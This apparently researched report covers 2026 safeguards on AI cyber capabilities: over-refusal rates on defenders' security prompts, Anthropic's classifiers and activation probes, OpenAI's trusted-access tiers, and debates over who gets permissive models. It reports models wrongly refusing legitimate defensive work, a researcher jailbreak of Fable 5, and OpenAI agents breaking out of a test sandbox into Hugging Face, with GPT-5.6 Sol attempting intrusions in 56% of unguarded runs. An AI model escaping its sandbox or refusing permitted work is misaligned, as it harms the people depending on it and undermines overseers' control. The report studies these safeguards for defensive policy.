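The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. But they were responding to more than individual words, because Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals much better from a prompt's overall meaning than from a list of its suspicious words. A defender's question about how a piece of malware survives a restart is close in meaning to an attacker's request for malware that does so.

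The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned the competition or being on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed these statements from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%, so harder tasks do not explain the whole difference. A model has some reason to distrust a claim that anybody can type, but the claim should not count against the honest defenders who routinely make it. A developer that wants to take authorisation into account has to check it outside the conversation.

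The paper appeared in March 2026, but these rates describe models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), not the newest products. They count the models' own refusals, including vague, unhelpful answers, but not blocks by the classifiers that developers have since added. The pattern probably matters more than the exact figures. Refusals could hamper defensive agents more than human defenders, because a person can rephrase a question or do the work by hand, while an agent may leave the system unprotected.

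### Anthropic's classifiers and probes

Anthropic accepts many wrongful refusals on purpose. For Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of its strongest model in June 2026, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding very difficult vulnerabilities | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
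| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks some low-risk requests as part of what it calls a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a slightly disguised harmful request is more likely to be blocked than allowed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If the classifiers block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

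OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.3-Codex was more permissive, since it gave logged-in users access to high-risk capabilities by default. But Fable 5 was a much stronger model, released four months later, so the difference may reflect the danger of the models as much as the companies' attitudes. The companies' categories also differ. Anthropic prohibits help with evading security software because real attackers use such techniques so often, which its study of 832 banned accounts also found, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly use them too. These cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, so Meta's scenario of large-scale confidence tricks needs a different filter.

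Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow it to find the rest. If many public models can find a flaw, a refusal from Fable 5 mainly hinders the people who would repair it. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a classifier would have to judge how difficult a flaw is to find before it has been discovered.

An incident in June 2026 tested this reasoning. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic, much weaker models could find the same flaws, so the jailbreak had not unlocked any unusual capability. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes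 more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

It is unclear how common those false alarms are. Tech Jacks Solutions reports Anthropic's early estimate that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to the older model. That estimate predates the stricter classifier and averages over all users. People who work on security every day would be switched far more often than most other users.

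The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Like the threat models, the scale uses the idea of uplift. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

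Anthropic has also worked on reducing the computing that classifiers need. Its first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but Anthropic reports that they increased computing use by 23.7%. Its example for that system comes from chemistry, where harmful requests are easier to tell from harmless ones, so the results may not carry over to cybersecurity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later two-stage system, much like OpenAI's. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines only those that the first flags. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a closer look, not a refusal. The two-stage system cut the extra computing by a factor of 5.4 compared with a single accurate classifier, with similar resistance to jailbreaks.

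Activation probes further reduce the computation needed for screening. While a model works on a reply, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany harmful content. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. Anthropic also considers probes harder to fool, since an attacker can control the words he types much more easily than the model's internal state. In its tests, probes and ordinary classifiers made different mistakes, so they worked better together. Probes do not solve the dual-use problem, however, because the same request produces the same activations whether a defender or an attacker sends it.

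### Safeguards on the newest models

OpenAI adopted a similar technique with GPT-5.6, adding activation classifiers for cyber misuse. It also improved the safety training for GPT-6 Astra, which refused far more jailbreak attempts than its predecessor. OpenAI reports that the improvement holds over longer sessions, which matters because coding agents work for hours.

The main change is that an account's history now affects how the model answers. If OpenAI considers an account higher-risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and monitoring covers more than the current conversation. This lets OpenAI restrict suspicious users without banning them or tightening the rules for everyone. It should help against projects that one person splits over several conversations, but Sun and colleagues' result suggests it will do little against attackers who use multiple accounts that OpenAI cannot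 link.

Astra also has safeguards against attacks that no user wants, like the one on Hugging Face. Automatic classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues, while tasks run through the API end. In a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident and may have prepared Astra well for that particular situation.

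OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. Its specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, also has automated checks. OpenAI says a customer whose activity passes the threshold can lose access for up to seven days, and can appeal to regain it sooner.

Anthropic's generally available models, which now include Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, still let everyone review code for security, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and checks of whether an exploit works. In July, it had listed taking malware apart to study it as a benign use of Fable 5 that the classifiers should allow. The newer warning may only be an admission of false alarms, but a false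 alarm could still interrupt an analyst in the middle of an incident. Anthropic advises professionals whose work it blocks to apply for its verification programme, which it divided into three levels of access in October 2026.

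## Who should get the strongest cyber capabilities?

Developers reserve their strongest cyber capabilities for vetted people and organisations, but they disagree about how many to admit. OpenAI's programme had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September 2026, while Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. Restricted access gives defenders a head start that probably lasts months, because open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, are not far behind. The head start protects people only if software owners install patches before it ends.

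### From the request to the person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. A shop owner and a thief can both send it, and a classifier cannot tell them apart. A developer that wants to help the owner and refuse the thief therefore has to find out who is asking.

Suppose 1,000 people want a working exploit and ten of them are criminals. A check that turns away nine of the criminals and a tenth of the honest applicants leaves one criminal among 892 approved users, so the share of criminals falls from 1% to about 0.1%. It also turns away 99 honest people. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much damage the nine criminals would have done and how badly the 99 honest people needed the exploit.

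An identity check can also deter misuse because it lets the developer trace misuse to a named person. But a genuine security engineer can still turn dishonest or lose control of their account.

The developer also has to decide who counts as a defender. Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, objects that AI policy discussions often reserve the word for people who watch deployed systems and respond to incidents. He would also include the engineers who design software and look for flaws while they write it. This matters especially for coding models, because the web shop's only defender may be a programmer without a security job title.

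### Trusted Access for Cyber, step by step

Individuals who want to join OpenAI's programme first prove their identity. They submit a photo of a government-issued identity document, which a company called Persona processes, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Businesses apply for a whole team through an OpenAI representative (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, 2026).

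OpenAI's classifiers are less likely to block security work by approved users. These users can sort and confirm vulnerabilities, analyse malware, reverse-engineer compiled programs, write rules for detecting attacks and test whether fixes work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) also lists what the safeguards still block, including stealing logins, hiding inside a network, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

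OpenAI illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, the web library. When a user asked for an exploit to check that a fix had worked, the default version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks which version of React is installed. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, also agreed to run it against a live address and broke into a test service.

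The published request names an address but includes no proof that the user has permission to attack it. The safeguard at this level therefore depends heavily on the earlier check of the user, the limits OpenAI sets on approved work, and later monitoring. OpenAI may restrict access to permissive models for customers whose data it does not keep, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it knows less about what they are doing.

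The last step is to protect approved accounts, because anyone who steals one gains its permissions. In June 2026, OpenAI began requiring phishing-resistant logins from individuals who use its most permissive models. From September, every individual in the programme needed a hardware security key, a physical device required to log in.

The programme grew quickly from a single identity check into a set of tiers:

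| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February | Individuals can verify their identity, and a few organisations get more permissive models |
| April | OpenAI adds tiers, starts expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gives the highest tier GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| May | Defenders of critical infrastructure get a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI unveils Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders |
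| June | OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders and lets security firms build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products |
| August | Daybreak splits into two tiers, Blue and Red, and Red users get GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| September | OpenAI promises $1 billion of subsidised access and support for essential services |

### What the two Daybreak tiers unlock

Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the separate filters that screen cyber requests from the public. These models still refuse some cyber requests because of their training. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, which refuse much less.

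OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits or getting around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

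Blue makes almost no difference for this kind of work. It could still be useful, because OpenAI built the test from unusually sensitive requests, while most defenders spend their time reviewing code, investigating alerts and checking repairs. The figures also measure how often a model agreed to help, not how often its answer worked.

GPT-5.6-Cyber differs from the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more in which requests it will carry out than in skill. It was better at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns, and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on the reporting test because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

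If the public model has much the same skill as the version for approved users but refuses to use it, an attacker who finds a good jailbreak does not need to pass the identity check. Trusted access can then be no more effective than the public model's safeguards at keeping dangerous capabilities from unapproved users.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High in cybersecurity, and rated the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. Mistakenly approving someone for access became more dangerous as the models improved, even if the checks stayed just as strict.

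### Narrower releases

Through Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a much smaller group of selected organisations for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that about 40 organisations got access, and that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. According to Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different*, those involved include Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and several security firms. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits.

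A small group with access to Mythos Preview can protect many people if its members maintain widely used software. When Apple repairs a flaw in its operating system, every customer who installs the update benefits without using the model. A 2026 article in Lawfare compares this arrangement to a quarantine that gives defenders a head start. The same writers had proposed something similar in 2025, a coalition of "keystone defenders" whose products much of the digital world depends on.

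Microsoft's security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, works only inside MDASH, the company's code-scanning system, and only for customers that Microsoft has reviewed and approved. Any use other than defensive work in that system is out of scope. Microsoft warns that security models with fewer guardrails can increase the risk of deliberate misuse and accidental harm, and accepts that its cautious model may refuse some legitimate work. Microsoft gave up less by restricting this small model than it would have by restricting one as capable as Mythos Preview.

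OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for some customers. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* reports that security companies can build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products, so their customers benefit from the model but only the companies have direct access to it. This reaches many more organisations than a list of approved users could, without giving each one direct control of a permissive agent.

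### The case for many defenders

OpenAI argues that waiting would mostly hold back people who follow the rules. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, says malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026) reports an example from soon afterwards. In May 2026, Google said it had stopped hackers who used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication, as part of a plan for mass attacks.

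Defensive work is also spread across many organisations. A water company has its own configurations, a bank has programs that nobody else runs, and no coalition of 40 technology firms will inspect them all. OpenAI adds a fairness argument in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It doesn't think a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants objective, increasingly automated checks that let large and small defenders qualify on the same terms.

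The argument is strongest for work on a user's own systems, because refusing to help the owner find a flaw protects nobody if an attacker can already find it with a public model. The argument is weaker for the most permissive models, because attackers who can already do harm with ordinary tools might do much more with better ones. OpenAI applies this distinction by limiting models trained for cybersecurity more tightly than its general ones.

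### The case for few

Each approved organisation adds a way for access to leak. Suppose each one has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 4% with 40 organisations and about 86% with 2,000. The expected number of leaks rises fiftyfold, from 0.04 to 2 a year.

A large programme can quickly cut off stolen accounts, but it cannot take back an exploit that an attacker has already copied. Legitimate customers can also cause harm by mistake. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It strongly encourages Daybreak customers to let an automatic reviewer check an agent's riskier actions before they happen, and to run security work away from sensitive systems and the open internet. OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test and into Hugging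 Face, so it is reasonable to worry about thousands of customers keeping equally capable agents in weaker sandboxes.

There is little direct evidence of how well vetting works. OpenAI's announcements of its programme give no figures for applicants it rejected, criminals it approved by mistake or approved users it later removed, so outsiders cannot estimate the failure rate that the argument depends on. In recorded cases of misuse, the spies behind the GTG-1002 campaign pretended to work for security firms, and affiliates of ShinyHunters ran attacks with access keys stolen from legitimate customers. An identity document is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt, and a hardware key is harder to steal than a password, so OpenAI's checks make both methods more difficult but do not rule out either.

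The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* that unrestricted access to models as skilled as a state's hackers would create significant misuse risks. This supports some form of control, but OpenAI doesn't propose unrestricted access, so the warning doesn't settle whether 40 organisations or 2,000 should have access.

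What each user can do matters more than how many users there are. Broad access is easier to justify for reviewing and repairing code, while narrow access is easier to justify for running exploits against live systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved towards this arrangement from opposite directions. OpenAI divided its programme into tiers, while Anthropic began with a short access list for its strongest model and later opened a verification programme with three levels. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) says the company works with both Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber, so large defenders do not have to choose between them.

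### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, publishes some of the most useful figures on what restricted access has achieved. It pairs models with human experts who check findings and prepare repairs for open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often have few maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives these totals:

| Stage | Number |
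|---|---|
| Open-source projects under review | 65 |
| Issues found | 1,885 |
| Repairs written and tested | 661 |
| Repairs accepted by maintainers | 458 |

Maintainers had accepted about one repair for every four issues. Some of the other findings may be wrong, minor or too recent for anyone to have dealt with, so they are not necessarily dangerous flaws left open. Maintainers accepted about 69% of the repairs, which suggests that expert checking produces work they can use. This is much better than the early result for Mythos Preview, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, but the two figures come from different stages and different kinds of project.

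OpenAI also says that Codex Security, its tool for scanning and repairing code, has helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web-page programs. An attacker could have combined the two flaws, and Google fixed the problem. OpenAI reports more than 400 further flaws in the core of a popular operating system and three critical ones in a popular database. In August, it was still working with others to disclose and repair these flaws.

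These are all the company's own counts, and none shows how many flaws people would have found anyway with public tools. Xint, a security firm, says it reproduced Mythos Preview's findings in two open-source projects and discovered 12 more zero-days in the same code. Xint has a commercial reason to advertise this result, but if it is right, restricting a model does not keep the flaws secret, because other researchers can find them with other tools.

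Finding a flaw can also create an emergency before it makes anyone safer. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had found two flaws that let a stranger take over a website running PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, the US National Security Agency told businesses to fix their sites immediately or take them offline, and at least nine countries shut down government websites as a precaution.

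### Organisations outside the programmes

Many of the organisations that most need help cannot easily use these programmes. War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, a critical commentary on Mythos Preview, points out that Glasswing initially left out governments along with the rest of the world. Admission alone would not solve the problem, because many defenders, especially in critical infrastructure, lack the money, expertise or incentives to use AI, or do not trust it, according to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*.

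OpenAI's answer is its $1 billion programme for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use within six months. A small water company might use the credit to find and test repairs, but could not use it to hire an engineer to install them. OpenAI has therefore added training and hands-on help through a pilot with an American organisation that shares threat information among public bodies. OpenAI has not said how many defenders are in the first group.

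Approval can also come too late. Mint's article describes a continuous 48-hour attack on OpenCode, a company that makes a coding tool. Frontier models helped at first, then refused when their safety filters intervened. OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's programme before the attack and, by coincidence, received approval during it.

The article proposes an emergency line through which the government would verify victims and give them monitored access to less restricted models for about 72 hours. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already knows many likely victims, since nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organisations use its free scanning service. But an attacker could pose as a victim and ask for urgent help. The article responds that lying to a government agency is a crime, but that would not deter an attacker in a country that will not extradite them. Registering organisations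 before an emergency, as OpenCode had tried to do, would be safer.

### What a few months can buy

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model that an attacker runs himself. An attacker with enough skill can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer has no account to ban.

In July 2026, AISI put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If that lag held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026. It would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027.

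These dates are rough. The gap has narrowed since 2025 and may still be shrinking, but open-weight models may take longer to catch up on whole operations than on single tasks. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reports that most assessments expect China to match the strongest American models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. That estimate is about what China can build, and Chinese developers don't have to publish all of it.

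A delay of a few months is still worth having if defenders use it. Suppose a vetted firm finds a flaw in hospital software on the first day of a six-month head start, and the supplier publishes a repair two months later. Half of the hospitals install it within a month, and the other half take six months. When open-weight models catch up, the faster hospitals have already fixed the flaw, but the slower ones need another two months.

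The hospitals become exposed earlier, when the supplier publishes the repair, because an attacker can then compare the old and new versions to learn what changed. The AI agents on the server that Google found have already done this. The slower hospitals are therefore exposed for five months longer than the faster ones. For three of those months, access controls still keep the strongest models from most attackers. Restricting the models does more to protect the search for unknown flaws than to protect people who are slow to install known repairs.

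Defenders need to use the head start to secure the software that most people depend on, confirming the most serious findings first and making repairs easy to install. The Lawfare article adds that someone has to turn models into tools that ordinary defenders can use. Each new frontier model can also renew the head start, because vetted defenders can search again with a better model than attackers can download. The head start can be renewed this way only while the leading developers stay ahead and keep access restricted.

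### Repairs outside the model

AI can already write some repairs much faster than organisations install them. At the final of an American government competition in August 2025, seven autonomous systems found 54 of 63 planted bugs and repaired 43. A repair took 45 minutes on average, while companies take weeks to install one, according to *AI Now Finds the Bugs Faster Than We Can Fix Them*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. Installing repairs faster is also risky, because a badly tested update can shut down a hospital, just as an attack can.

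Some systems cannot be repaired. The article's examples are a water company's controller certified in 2011 and a medical pump whose maker has changed hands twice, where there may be no source code or supplier left. It recommends changing the program's layout in memory as it runs, so that an exploit written for the old layout fails. That would delay attackers, but the strongest models may be able to get around some of it. The upper levels of ExploitBench already require exploits that survive changes in memory layout. An owner who cannot repair an old machine may do better to disconnect it from other systems.

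In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Peter Haigh writes that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculus "for all organisations", a much wider group than the companies that get special models. The NCSC had also worked with AISI on AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which proposes using AI to strengthen systems before an attack and to detect threats.

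In the test behind the December warning, OpenAI's models took over AISI's simulated company with help from a misconfigured router, on a network whose software lacked the latest updates and where no defender was watching. Companies can check configurations, install updates and respond to alarms without access to a restricted model, though these steps would not stop every attack. Detection may be especially useful for now, because Google has found that attackers' AI tools are fast but leave noticeable traces.

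In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a larger role for governments. It wants governments to require AI developers, the businesses that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for public investment in modern defences and stronger public institutions, and says insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance were problems long before AI. OpenAI sells defensive tools and would gain from some of this spending, though poor maintenance would be worth fixing whichever company's tools a government bought.

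The rules for hosting companies could address part of the open-weight problem. A business that rents out a downloaded model could check its customers and watch for attacks, much as OpenAI does. The rules would not cover a criminal who ran the same model on his own computers, and only his target's security could stop him.
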